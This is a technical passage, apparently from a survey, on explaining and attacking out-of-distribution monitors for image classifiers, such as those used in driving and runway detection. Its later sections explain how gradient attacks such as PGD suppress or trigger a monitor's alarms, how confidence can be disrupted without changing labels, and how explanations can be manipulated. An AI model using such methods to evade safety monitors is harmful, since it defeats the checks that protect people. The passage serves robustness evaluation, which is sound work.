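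A designer can also compute the gradients before deployment. Amit and colleagues did this for their detector, FOOD, which needs no backward pass in operation. Its score compares the likelihood of the predicted class with the average for the other classes. During development, the team used the gradient of this score to alter in-distribution images until the score marked them as unusual, usually within four steps. They then trained an extra output neuron to separate the altered images from the originals. On a CIFAR-100 classifier, this neuron reduced the average FPR95 over four OOD datasets from 34% to 13%.

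Object detectors are a harder case. Hashemi and colleagues point out that scores based on the largest logit carry over from classifying whole images to classifying each pixel, but not directly to object detection, where some parts of the image belong to no class. An engineer can differentiate the confidence of one box, but if the network misses a pedestrian, the final output has no box for that pedestrian and so no confidence to differentiate. The engineer would have to use the candidate boxes that the software discarded.

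Deployed software often lacks the code for a backward pass, and quantisation can remove the gradient even from a smooth score. Quantised software saves time and memory by storing values in a small number of levels. If it represents logits between −20 and 20 with 256 levels, each level is about 0.16 wide, and a smaller change in a logit may have no effect. Strictly speaking, the deployed score is then a step function, even if it uses the smooth energy formula.

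Without a backward pass, an engineer can still estimate the gradient by changing each input value slightly and running the deployed software again. For a 224 by 224 colour image, one gradient takes 150,528 extra runs, or about 25 minutes at 10 milliseconds each. If the software is quantised, many of those changes would leave the score exactly the same. It is more practical to differentiate a full-precision copy of the network and check it against the deployed version. Before attacking TriScore, Gursoy and Mansard similarly confirmed that their differentiable version reproduced the deployed detector's scores on unaltered images. For a quantised monitor, the check should include images with scores close to the threshold, where a small rounding difference can decide whether the alarm sounds.

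## Can the gradient explain why a monitor raised an alarm?

An alarm shows only that the monitor's score crossed the threshold. To fix the cause, an engineer needs to know what in the image made the score high. The input gradient measures how the score would respond to a small change in the image, so it doesn't show this directly. Other methods use the gradient to divide the score among the pixels, or to search for a similar image that would not have caused an alarm.

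Most explanation methods for image networks explain the predicted class, for example by marking the pixels that led the network to report a runway. After an alarm, that prediction may well be wrong. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, argue that an explanation of an uncertain prediction can reflect accidents of training, such as the random starting weights, more than patterns in the input. They suggest explaining the uncertainty instead. Engineers can do this with many of the same methods by replacing the class probability with the monitor's score.

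### Sensitivity and contribution

Suppose a monitor uses the squared Mahalanobis distance from the training mean, with only two features, haze and blur. (The features inside a real network rarely have such clear meanings.) The features are uncorrelated, their means are 0, and their variances are 1 for haze and 0.25 for blur. An image with haze 3 and blur 1 scores

3²/1 + 1²/0.25 = 9 + 4 = 13.

The gradient of the score is (2 × 3/1, 2 × 1/0.25), or (6, 8), so a slight increase in blur raises the score faster than an equal increase in haze. But haze contributes 9 of the 13 points, so removing it would lower the score to 4, while removing the blur would lower it only to 9. An engineer who used the gradient to rank the causes of the alarm would wrongly put blur first.

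The rankings differ because the score is more sensitive to blur, which varies less than haze in the training data, but in this image haze is further from its mean (three standard deviations, compared with two for blur).

A plain gradient map colours each pixel by the size of its derivative, so it shows how sensitive the score is to that pixel. In *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023) found such maps noisy and ambiguous when applied to the uncertainty of image classifiers. SmoothGrad, a common way to reduce the noise, adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their gradients. The resulting map is smoother but still shows sensitivity. In the example, the average would still be (6, 8).

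### Dividing the score among the inputs

Integrated gradients compares the image x with a reference image b, the baseline. The method moves from the baseline to the image in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each entry by the total change in that input:

cᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average of ∂s/∂xᵢ between b and x).

The contributions add up to s(x) − s(b), the difference in score between the image and the baseline. This property is called completeness.

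With the training mean as the baseline in the haze example, the gradient grows steadily from (0, 0) to (6, 8), so its average is (3, 4). Multiplying the features by this average gives contributions of 3 × 3 = 9 for haze and 1 × 4 = 4 for blur, which add up to the score of 13. Using the final gradient instead would give 18 and 8, which add up to 26, twice the actual score.

Contributions can also be negative. Suppose haze and blur each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. An image with haze 2 and blur 1 then has a score of 5, to which haze contributes about 6.7 and blur about −1.7. Images with that much haze usually have more blur, so adding a little blur would lower the score.

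The main objection to integrated gradients is that the contributions depend on the baseline. In the original example, an engineer could choose as the baseline a slightly hazy, blurred image with haze 1 and blur 1, which scores 5. The contributions would then be 8 for haze and 0 for blur. Both results are correct, since the original compares the image with an average training image and this one compares it with a blurred image. The explanation is therefore meaningless unless the engineer states the baseline.

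A black image is a common baseline for classifiers but a poor one for many monitors, because it may be very unusual. If the black image had an OOD score of 0.70 and the runway image had a score of 0.60, the contributions would add up to −0.10 and would explain why the runway image is less unusual than the black one. Wang and colleagues similarly note that integrated gradients accounts for all the uncertainty only if the baseline has none. An engineer can reduce the problem by using ordinary training images with low scores as baselines and checking whether several of them lead to the same explanation.

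UA-Backprop, a method by Wang and colleagues, needs no baseline and explains the uncertainty of an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task. A monitor can use the epistemic part of this uncertainty as an OOD score, because it comes from a lack of knowledge and tends to be high where training data are sparse. Wang and colleagues calculate it as the entropy of the networks' average probabilities minus the average entropy of each network's own probabilities. If two networks give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the result is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both give (0.5, 0.5), the result is zero, because their outputs are identical, although both indicate an ambiguous image.

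UA-Backprop divides the uncertainty among the classes, passes each share back to the logits and then spreads it over the pixels. At every step it scales the weights to add up to 1, so the pixel values always add up to the uncertainty. This property, called completeness, is therefore little evidence that the method has marked the right pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes more generally that a method with completeness built in passes a completeness test trivially.

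### The smallest change that would silence the alarm

A counterfactual explanation is a similar input that gives a different result. Suppose the alarm in the haze example sounds when the score exceeds 6.76. The nearest image that the monitor would accept has haze 2.4 and blur 0.5, so haze and blur fall by similar amounts, 0.6 and 0.5. If the engineer measures distance in standard deviations instead, the nearest accepted image has haze 2.16 and blur 0.72, and most of the change is in the haze. A counterfactual needs no baseline, but it depends on how the engineer measures distance.

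With real images, a search over the pixels usually finds a change that is useless as an explanation. Antorán and colleagues show an example in which a model is uncertain about a handwritten digit, and one step along the gradient turns the digit into a noisy image with low uncertainty. The noise stops the alarm without correcting anything a person would regard as its cause.

Their method, CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations), limits the search to plausible images. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds an image from the code. CLUE starts from the code of the uncertain image and repeatedly adjusts it to minimise

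uncertainty of the rebuilt image + λ × distance from the original image,

where λ sets how much a change costs. The distance is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which encourages the search to leave most pixels alone. Gradients flow from the uncertainty through the classifier and the autoencoder to the code. The search stops after at most 35 steps, and the difference between the final image and the original is the explanation. For a badly written digit, it might be a corrected lower stroke.

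CLUE needs a differentiable score and a good autoencoder. When Antorán and colleagues used a small autoencoder on handwritten digits, compressing and rebuilding an uncertain image was alone enough to make the classifier much more confident. The explanations then included features that the autoencoder had failed to reproduce, which were unrelated to the classifier's uncertainty. This is a serious problem for an OOD monitor, because an autoencoder trained on ordinary images is likely to be worst at reproducing unusual ones.

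There may also be several good counterfactuals. For a rejected runway image, either less haze or stronger runway markings might be enough for the monitor to accept it. *δ-CLUE* (2021) extends the method to find a varied set of changes within a fixed distance of the original code. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a summary version that lets practitioners audit a model without a separate search for every input.

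Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, build the detector itself from counterfactuals. For each class other than the predicted one, they find an input that the network assigns to that class and measure its distance from the original input in the second-to-last layer. They average these distances and divide by the original input's distance to the training mean. Unusual inputs tend to lie nearer to the boundaries between classes, so a small average is grounds for an alarm. The search uses stored training examples and no gradients.

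On image classifiers, the detector had an average AUROC of 93.5% for CIFAR-10 (compared with 93.4% for the best competitor), 97.1% for CIFAR-100 (82.9%) and 92.6% for a 200-class version of ImageNet (90.2%). The search procedure that produced the large gain on CIFAR-100 scored only 91.3% on CIFAR-10, where the 93.5% came from a different procedure. Scoring a CIFAR-100 image took 8.74 milliseconds, compared with about 0.53 for a method that estimates the distance to the class boundaries.

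Stoica and colleagues illustrate such an explanation with a classifier trained only on the digits 0 to 5, which labelled an 8 as a 3. The detector retrieved the most similar training images from each class, and these showed that the 8 was closer to the 2s than to the 3s. A person could see that none of the images matched the 8. But these counterfactuals change the predicted class, which may not stop the alarm. An input moved just across a class boundary would still be close to that boundary, so this detector would probably still flag it.

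### Do the explanations match the monitor?

An explanation can look sensible and still be wrong about why the monitor raised an alarm. A common test alters the pixels that the explanation marks as most important and checks whether the score falls. Wang and colleagues blurred up to 5% of the pixels in highly uncertain images, starting with those that contributed most, and recorded the largest reduction in epistemic uncertainty. Blur IG in the table is a version of integrated gradients that follows a series of blurred images. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

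| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-Backprop | 85.0% | 84.8% | 30.2% | 75.8% |
| Plain gradient | 74.1% | 79.8% | 27.6% | 70.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 77.9% | 80.0% | 25.5% | 73.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 72.5% | 82.7% | 27.0% | 77.3% |
| Blur IG | 51.5% | 97.1% | 31.8% | 89.6% |
| CLUE | 87.4% | 62.8% | 14.8% | 35.2% |

UA-Backprop had the best average across the four datasets and two blurring limits, although Blur IG beat it on three datasets at the 5% limit. Plain gradients were not far behind. CLUE did well on handwritten digits but badly on photographs, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of building a good generative model for complex images. The test may also be unfair to CLUE, because it blurs the pixels CLUE marks instead of making the change CLUE proposes. The results table has no row for randomly chosen pixels, so it ranks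 the methods but doesn't show how much of the reduction blurring random pixels would have achieved.

Maps can also improve training. Wang and colleagues used them to direct a classifier's attention while retraining it on 500 to 4,000 images per dataset. Average accuracy rose from 48.8% to 51.4% with UA-Backprop maps and to 49.7% with plain gradient maps.

Tests of this kind are harder to interpret for an OOD score than for a class probability. Blurring or blanking part of an image can make it more unusual, so the score may rise even if the explanation marked the right place. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that explanations of language models should use alterations that were included in training. It also criticizes gradient methods because a local derivative need not predict the effect of the larger changes that people care about. Both problems apply to images.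 In the haze example, the gradient predicts that removing the haze would lower the score by 18, but the score falls by only 9.

Different tests can also disagree. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, used eight metrics to evaluate explanations of uncertainty on a table of wine measurements and the MNIST digits. To obtain the uncertainty, they ran a network repeatedly with some neurons or connections randomly switched off. They explained each run's prediction and used the variation between these explanations to attribute the uncertainty.

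When the team switched off neurons, a test on the digits that blurred the most important pixels gave four methods almost identical scores, between 0.745 and 0.749. Another measure compared each explanation with a mathematical approximation of how the uncertainty should spread to the pixels, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. One of the same methods scored 0.95 on this measure and another scored 0.08, a difference that an engineer who ran only the blurring test would have missed.

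The team also inverted the colours of small patches of each digit and checked whether the patches became more important in the explanation. On average, they became less important for every method. This could mean that the explanations missed the cause of the uncertainty, or that inverting a patch doesn't make the network uncertain in the way the test assumes.

On the wine data, gradient-based explanations barely changed when Schiller and colleagues repeated the calculation with a different random seed. The rank correlation between repetitions was about 0.97, compared with at most 0.13 for LIME and SHAP, two methods that alter the input and observe the output. The theory behind this way of explaining uncertainty does not hold for explainers that rely on random sampling, so the result isn't a general argument against LIME, SHAP or similar methods. The team included both partly to check that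 its measures would detect this instability.

Engineers can run a simpler sanity check by replacing the network's weights with random numbers and computing the map again. If the map still outlines the runway, it mostly shows edges in the image and reveals little about the network. The same check is also useful for the monitor's own parameters, such as the class means and the covariance matrix. Scores that use the same layer share a large part of their gradient, so a map can depend on the network and still reveal almost nothing about the monitor. Failing a check is a good reason to reject a method, but passing is only a minimum requirement.

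Antorán and colleagues checked counterfactuals in another way. They trained a generative model on real data and treated it as the true source of the data, which let them calculate the true uncertainty of any input. They then trained a classifier on artificial samples from this model. A counterfactual that only exploited a weakness of the classifier would not reduce the true uncertainty. On digits, the gradient step scored 0.66 and 0.68 for two kinds of uncertainty, while CLUE scored 0.26 and 0.27, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst. The gradient step beat CLUE on only two of the ten tasks, both of which used tabular data with few features.

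None of these measures shows whether an explanation helps anyone. Antorán and colleagues tested this with machine-learning graduate students, using two tables of data, one on law students and one on criminal defendants. In each question, participants saw a case on which the model was uncertain and a similar case on which it was certain, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. For each way of choosing the certain case, ten people answered 18 questions.

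| How the certain case was chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| By other people | 62.2% |
| At random | 61.7% |
| One step along the gradient | 52.8% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so people learned almost nothing from the gradient step, and a random example was more useful. The result supports constrained counterfactuals over raw gradients, but it comes from tables with only four and seven features. A driver or pilot who must react to an alarm within seconds has a very different task from a student comparing two short tables. An engineer studying recorded alarms is more likely to use these explanations.

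### Explanations used as scores

Some monitors turn the explanation into a score instead of showing it to a person. In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) tested a monitor of the same name in a driving simulator. It monitors a network that steers a car to keep it in its lane. For each camera image, it uses SmoothGrad to map the pixels that most affect the steering angle. The map tends to concentrate on the edges of the lane in normal driving, but much of it may spread to the background shortly before a failure.

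Stocco and colleagues tried three ways of reducing a map to a number: taking its average brightness, taking the average change from the previous map, and measuring how badly an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving reproduces the map. They fitted a probability distribution to the numbers from normal driving and set the threshold according to how many false alarms they would tolerate.

These reductions can lose important information. An average does not depend on where the bright pixels are, so it would stay the same if they moved from the lane to the trees at the same brightness. The average change would be zero, because Stocco and colleagues add up the changes with their signs, and the losses on the lane would cancel the gains on the trees. Of the three numbers, only the autoencoder's error can reflect such a shift.

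The simulations included bad weather, poor lighting and defects deliberately introduced into the steering network. ThirdEye predicted up to 98% of the more than 350 failures, up to three seconds in advance. Stocco and colleagues report a 30% improvement over SelfOracle, a monitor that looks only at the camera images. The advantage was greatest for the defective networks, where ThirdEye predicted 85% more failures on average. This makes sense because a defect in the network doesn't make the camera image look unusual. The 98% is for the best configuration in a simulator, and it doesn't measure how well ThirdEye works against an attacker who alters the image.

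*Attribution-based confidence metric for deep neural networks* (2019) proposes a confidence score for classifiers that needs neither the training data nor an ensemble. The score was low on OOD images and on images altered by several well-known attacks, where the classifier was also often wrong. Those attacks targeted the classifier and were not adapted to manipulate the score.

*NERO* (2025) bases an OOD score for medical images on how relevant individual neurons are to the output. In its examples, the relevance maps for familiar images concentrate on anatomical landmarks, while those for unfamiliar images are fainter and more spread out. Schotschneider and colleagues list two more monitors of this type. One models the input, output and explanation together and checks for objects in the wrong context. The other, for traffic signs, combines saliency maps with confidence scores and checks for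 adversarial changes.

A monitor of this kind also has the weaknesses of the explanation it uses. If the explanation comes from a gradient, every alarm decision needs at least one backward pass, and SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy of the image. Computing the gradient of the resulting score with respect to the image then involves second derivatives.

### Explanations without gradients

Occlusion needs only the monitor's score, so it also works when the score changes in steps or the supplier provides no gradients. The engineer covers one patch of the image, runs the monitor again and records the change in score, then repeats this for each patch. A 224 by 224 pixel image divided into patches of 16 by 16 pixels takes 196 runs, or about two seconds at 10 milliseconds each. Finer maps need more runs, and Wang and colleagues note that methods of this kind often need thousands for one image.

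The patch that covers part of the image acts as a baseline and causes similar problems. A grey square on a runway is unusual, so it may raise the OOD score wherever the engineer puts it. Antorán and colleagues adapted an occlusion method that fills the covered area with what a generative model predicts should be there. On images of digits, it scored 0.38 and 0.50 on their scale, better than the gradient step but worse than CLUE.

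Occlusion can also disagree with integrated gradients even when both work correctly. In the example with correlated haze and blur, setting the haze to zero lowers the score from 5 to 2.8, but setting the blur to zero raises it to 11.1. The changes don't add up to the score, because the effect of removing one feature depends on the other.

Pixels may be the wrong level at which to explain an alarm. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-Of-Distribution Detectors* (2022) argues that people find high-level concepts easier to understand, and uses them to explain detectors such as the energy score. If the classifier labels an image as a dolphin, the method compares the concepts in that image with those in ordinary dolphin images. A user can then judge whether the differences justify rejecting the image.

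Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, build the monitor from readable rules. They run the perception network on images with known contents and record where it makes mistakes, along with each image's operating conditions, such as the weather, type of road, time of day and contrast. A learning algorithm groups similar conditions around typical examples and attaches a prediction to each group. In one example, the rule predicts no error for clear weather, a city street, daytime and a contrast of 0.67.

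The rules are fuzzy, so conditions can belong to a group to varying degrees. Membership is 1 for conditions identical to the group's typical example and falls towards 0 as they become less similar. The algorithm can keep learning as new data arrive, which helps when engineers retrain the perception network.

Each group also provides evidence for a safety case. If the network made mistakes on 5 of the 100 images in a group, the estimated error rate is 5%, and the method adds a margin of about 4 percentage points, at 95% confidence, to account for the limited sample. Salvi and colleagues report that, on recorded driving data, the monitor improved safety more than existing monitors did while still allowing the vehicle to carry out its task.

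The rule that causes the alarm is also the explanation, so the explanation always matches the monitor. The runway detector's OOD monitor has the same advantage, since each alarm comes from a named property such as brightness. But such monitors can explain an alarm only in terms of conditions that the designers chose to measure. A rule about weather and contrast won't identify a reflection on the runway or a sticker on a road sign. The rule is also based on an association, so fixing the contrast might not fix the error.

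### When the explanation changes and the score does not

Two images can have the same score for different reasons. In the original haze example, an image with haze 2 and blur 1.5 also scores 13, because 2²/1 + 1.5²/0.25 = 4 + 9. The two contributions are reversed, so blur is now the main cause. An attacker who could change an image from haze 3 and blur 1 to haze 2 and blur 1.5 would change the explanation without changing the score.

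In this example the features have to move a long way, but a small change to many pixels may move a network's features that far. The gradient can also change abruptly where the network's response bends sharply. An attacker could search for a change that alters the map as much as possible while keeping the score almost constant.

Schiller and colleagues measured a milder version of this effect. They made 50 random changes to each input, kept those that left the uncertainty almost the same, and divided the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input. On the wine data, the largest ratio for integrated gradients averaged 26 with one way of estimating uncertainty and 35 with the other. On the digits, it was close to zero. Because the changes were random, the low figure for digits is weak evidence that an attacker could not manipulate the explanation.

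If people use the explanation only to investigate alarms, such an attack doesn't suppress the alarm, but it could mislead them about the cause. They might, for example, clean a camera lens when someone had tampered with the image. Comparing several methods and baselines would make the deception harder, though an attacker who knew about them could include them all in the search. In a monitor such as ThirdEye, a change to the explanation can change the alarm itself, even if the steering angle stays the same.

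## How far can a small change to the image move the score?

An engineer who relies on a monitor needs to know how small a change to the image can flip the alarm. Adding random noise to recorded images and counting the flips reveals very little about the worst case, though the test is easy to run and needs no gradient.

Suppose, for example, that the score is linear and that the earlier invented runway image has a score of 0.60, with an alarm threshold of 0.50. Each of the image's 150,528 values has a derivative of either +0.0001 or −0.0001. If each value can change by at most 4/255, the worst change lowers the score by about 0.24, because all the effects add up.

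Now suppose the engineer also moves every value by 4/255, but tosses a coin to choose each direction. Roughly half of the effects raise the score and half lower it, so they almost cancel out. The total has a standard deviation of

√150,528 × 0.0001 × 4/255 ≈ 0.0006.

The worst change moves the score about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as far as a typical random pattern does, although both changes are equally large at every pixel. To silence the alarm, the score has to fall by 0.10, which is 164 standard deviations of the random change. A random pattern has less than a 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ chance of doing this, so the engineer could test noise for years without seeing a failure. With the gradient, the engineer can find a failing image in one step and calculate the smallest budget that would be enough, which is 0.10 / (150,528 × 0.0001), or about 1.7/255.

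For a linear score with this many inputs, the ratio is at most 388, and it reaches that only if every value matters equally. If only 100 values mattered, all equally, the ratio would be 10. If the derivatives followed a bell curve centred on zero, it would be about 310.

### Following the gradient in both directions

Real scores are not linear, so a thorough search takes many small steps. In projected gradient descent (PGD), a widely used version of this search, each step moves every value by a fixed amount α against the sign of its derivative at the current image. The software then pulls back any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the valid brightness range:

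xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ − α × sign(∇s(xₜ))).

When ε is 4/255 and α is 1/255, a pixel value whose derivative keeps the same sign reaches its limit after four steps and stays there. If the derivative changes sign, the value moves back. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step version, in which α equals ε.

When s is an OOD score, the minus sign makes this a missed-alarm attack, and a plus sign makes it a false-alarm attack. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, call the first an overconfidence attack and the second an underconfidence attack. In their examples, an attacker could make a crowd-counting system report too little uncertainty, so that police may trust a count that bad lighting has made too low, or make a tumour-outlining system report too much, so that doctors waste time rechecking good results.

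If PGD finds a small change that fools the monitor, the engineer knows the monitor can be fooled on that image. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that no such change exists, because a longer search or a different starting point might have succeeded.

### An early test on strong detectors

In January 2022, Fort ran this kind of search against some of the strongest OOD detectors of the time. He altered 128 CIFAR-10 images, which a detector for a CIFAR-100 classifier should flag, and left the CIFAR-100 images unchanged. The attack took 30 small steps, following the gradient of whichever score was under test. Three of the four scores came from the same large vision transformer, and the fourth used CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. The CLIP detector has one list of words for the familiar classes and another for the unfamiliar ones, and compares the image's best match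 on each list.

| Score | AUROC before the attack | AUROC at a budget of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.28% | 27.48% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| CLIP with two word lists | 94.68% | under 10% |

Three of the four scores ended below 50%, so they tended to rate the altered OOD images as more normal than real in-distribution images. In one example, the attack lowered the Mahalanobis score of an aeroplane photograph from about 2,800, typical of the OOD images, to about 600, well inside the normal range. Fort also shows a false-alarm attack that raises the score of a crab photograph from about 1,000 to about 2,800, but gives no overall figures for that direction.

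The MSP did worst of the three transformer scores. Its gradient is weak at high confidence, but a missed-alarm attack starts from images on which the network tends to be less confident.

The size of the drop depends heavily on whether the attacker changes the image before or after it is enlarged. CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and Fort enlarged them to 384 by 384 for the transformer. The attack in the table changed the enlarged images, so it could adjust 442,368 values instead of 3,072. When Fort allowed changes only to the original pixels, in a smaller test, the AUROC fell to 93.11% for the Mahalanobis distance and 90.13% for the relative version, which therefore lost its advantage. An attacker who can edit a camera's output would not face this restriction, because camera images are usually at least as large as the network's input.

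Images that are easy to recognise as unusual were no safer. With house numbers (SVHN) as the OOD images, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 99.40% to 34.47%, and the relative Mahalanobis AUROC from 97.19% to 43.22%. Averaging the scores of two networks helped somewhat. In a separate test on 224 by 224 pixel images, the Mahalanobis AUROC under attack was about 55% for each network alone and 68.67% for the average, even though the attack targeted the average directly.

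### Later figures for both kinds of attack

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) provides more recent figures. It mainly presents a defence called ROSS, but it also reports attacks on several undefended scores on ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional classifier. Each attack used 40 PGD steps. The missed-alarm attack altered the OOD images, and the false-alarm attack altered the in-distribution ones. The table gives AUROC percentages averaged over six OOD datasets. The fDBD score estimates the distance to the boundaries between classes.

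| Score and attack | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 2/255 | CIFAR-100, 4/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, missed alarm | 57.8 | 25.1 | 3.8 | 43.1 | 21.8 | 5.7 |
| MSP, false alarm | 68.4 | 48.7 | 27.9 | 49.7 | 32.4 | 18.5 |
| Energy, missed alarm | 55.2 | 22.9 | 3.2 | 47.4 | 22.7 | 5.2 |
| Energy, false alarm | 72.3 | 51.2 | 20.8 | 48.8 | 20.5 | 2.1 |
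| fDBD, missed alarm | 69.5 | 43.5 | 17.9 | 51.2 | 30.4 | 11.0 |
| fDBD, false alarm | 76.2 | 58.9 | 35.5 | 54.7 | 32.9 | 11.0 |

Stoica and colleagues do not give the AUROC of these scores without an attack, but Chen and colleagues measured 89.8% for the MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier, which is a rough guide to the starting point. Under the attack at 8/255, the MSP put only about 4 in 100 pairs of images in the right order.

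The FPR95 for that attack was 99.99%, so almost every altered OOD image would have passed. FPR95 also rises above 99% for false-alarm attacks, but it is less informative there. The OOD images in that test are unaltered, so the share that passes can change only if the evaluation moves the threshold to accept 95% of the altered in-distribution images. A deployed monitor would keep its old threshold and raise alarms on those images.

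On CIFAR-10, missed-alarm attacks did more damage than false-alarm attacks at every budget. One possible reason is that a false-alarm attack can push the MSP toward its minimum only by bringing several classes close to a tie. If a step goes too far, another class takes the lead and the confidence rises again. The gradient can also round to zero on images that the network classifies with near-certainty, which would prevent the search from starting. The energy score has neither problem, because all the logits can shrink together. This fits the CIFAR-100 results at 8/255, where the false-alarm attack reduced the AUROC to 18.5% for the MSP and 2.1% for the energy score. Some of the MSP's apparent resistance may therefore come from the search failing to find stronger attacks.

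In the same experiments, random noise affected detection much less than an attack did. Stoica and colleagues added noise to 25 copies of each image and took the median score. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, which is about 25 brightness levels if the pixel values run from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, with generalised entropy (GEN) as the basic score, this median still had an AUROC of 83.7%. A missed-alarm attack that changed no pixel by more than 8 levels reduced the AUROC of plain GEN to 3.5%.

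### Why ODIN and PRO resist one direction better

Before scoring an image, ODIN alters it to raise the network's confidence, while PRO alters it to lower the confidence. Stoica and colleagues argue that each method offers some protection against attacks that push the score in the same direction as its own alteration, but little against attacks that push it the other way.

In an invented example, an ordinary image has a confidence of 0.95 and an unusual one 0.55. A false-alarm attack lowers the ordinary image to 0.40, which puts the two in the wrong order. PRO then lowers the unusual image from 0.55 to 0.35, but the attacked image is already near its minimum and falls only from 0.40 to 0.36, which barely restores the right order. If a missed-alarm attack instead raises the unusual image from 0.55 to 0.999, PRO might lower it to 0.98 and the ordinary image from 0.95 to 0.93, which leaves them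 in the wrong order.

ODIN's step raises the confidence of ordinary images towards the maximum of 1, which leaves an attacker less room to raise an unusual image's confidence above theirs. The step gives no comparable protection against a false-alarm attack.

The measurements only partly support this. They are AUROC percentages at a perturbation budget of 4/255, with each method listed next to a score that it modifies or resembles.

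| Score | CIFAR-10, false alarm | CIFAR-10, missed alarm | CIFAR-100, false alarm | CIFAR-100, missed alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.7 | 25.1 | 32.4 | 21.8 |
| ODIN | 50.4 | 25.9 | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| GEN | 52.4 | 24.1 | 23.2 | 23.3 |
| PRO with GEN | 71.9 | 41.3 | 24.0 | 22.8 |
| fDBD | 58.9 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 30.4 |
| PRO with fDBD | 72.4 | 47.6 | 38.8 | 28.4 |

PRO with fDBD behaves as expected. On CIFAR-100, it improves on fDBD by about 6 points against false alarms and does 2 points worse against missed alarms. With GEN, however, PRO helps almost equally against both kinds of error on CIFAR-10 and makes hardly any difference on CIFAR-100.

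ODIN shows the expected pattern on CIFAR-100, where it beats the MSP by about 10 points against missed alarms and trails it by about 5 against false alarms. These figures follow the paper's results table, but its discussion swaps them. On CIFAR-10, the two scores stay within about 5 points of each other at every budget, with no clear pattern. ODIN also applies a temperature, so its step may not explain the whole difference on CIFAR-100.

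The attacks on these two methods may also have been weaker than they could have been. Stoica and colleagues took the gradients from the base score, so the search may have left out the extra step that ODIN or PRO adds. An attacker could easily include PRO's step, which needs no second derivatives.

### Changing the confidence but not the label

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, designed an attack that changes a network's confidence score without changing any predicted label. The attack alters the image in a single step, which lowers the confidence if the prediction is correct and raises it if the prediction is wrong. If the step changes the label, the attack halves it and tries again. After 15 failures, it leaves the image unchanged.

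Accuracy therefore stays the same, so anyone who monitors only accuracy would notice nothing. To measure the damage, Galil and El-Yaniv imagined a system that accepts only its most confident predictions. They calculated the error rate among the accepted predictions for every possible share accepted, then averaged the results.

For EfficientNetB0, an ImageNet classifier with 77.67% accuracy, this average error was 6.9% without an attack. An attack with full access to the network and a budget of 0.005, or about 1.3/255, raised it to 55.3%. The average would be 22.3%, the overall error rate, if confidence were unrelated to correctness, and 55.8% if every wrong prediction had a higher confidence than every correct one. The attack therefore reversed the ranking almost completely, and almost all of the most confident 20% of predictions would have been wrong.

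Such small changes are enough because the attack doesn't have to change the predicted class. The average step the software ended up using was about 0.65 of a brightness level. At a budget of 0.0005, about an eighth of a level, the average error was 29.2%, worse than with a meaningless confidence score. But an ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so rounding would erase a change that small. The result applies to an attacker who can alter the values after the software has converted them to decimals, which requires much more access than editing an image file.

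The attacker also needs to know which predictions are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that another accurate model could supply the labels. An attacker who wants to hide one specific error needs to know only about that error, so this requirement matters most for large-scale attacks.

The attack does not require full access to the network. When Galil and El-Yaniv computed the changes on ten other networks and used only EfficientNetB0's output labels, the average error rose to 18.5% at a budget of 0.005 and 30.1% at 0.05. The larger budget allows a change of nearly 13 brightness levels, considerably more than the others.

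### Disagreement between several networks

Some monitors measure how much several networks disagree, or how much one network's answers vary between runs when dropout randomly switches off some of its neurons. These monitors might seem harder to fool, since a single change to the image has to work on every network or in every run.

Ledda and colleagues attacked both types on CIFAR-10 classifiers and looked only at missed alarms. One of their attacks directly minimises the variance between the predictions. Another, the stabilising attack, raises the average probability of the class that the networks already favour. The stabilising attack worked better overall, because drawing every prediction towards the same answer removes the disagreement and makes the average more confident. Neither attack reduced the classifiers' accuracy.

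To test OOD detection, Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 altered CIFAR-100 images. As the permitted alterations grew larger, the monitors began to reject the CIFAR-10 images before the altered ones. A separate monitor, which measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class centre, also deteriorated quickly under small changes.

Ledda and colleagues rank ensembles as the least robust of the methods they tested, because the attacks reduced the variance between five networks to about 0.000001 at 8/255, compared with about 0.0001 for networks trained with dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles resisted their attack better than a single network did, and that larger ensembles resisted it better than small ones. These findings can both be true, because the first compares ensembles with other methods and the second compares them with single networks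 and with ensembles of other sizes.

The advantage of five networks over one also shrinks as the budget grows. At a budget of 0.0005, the average error among accepted predictions was 15.5% for five ResNet-50 networks and 26.9% for one. At 0.005, it was 52.3% for five and 55.5% for one.

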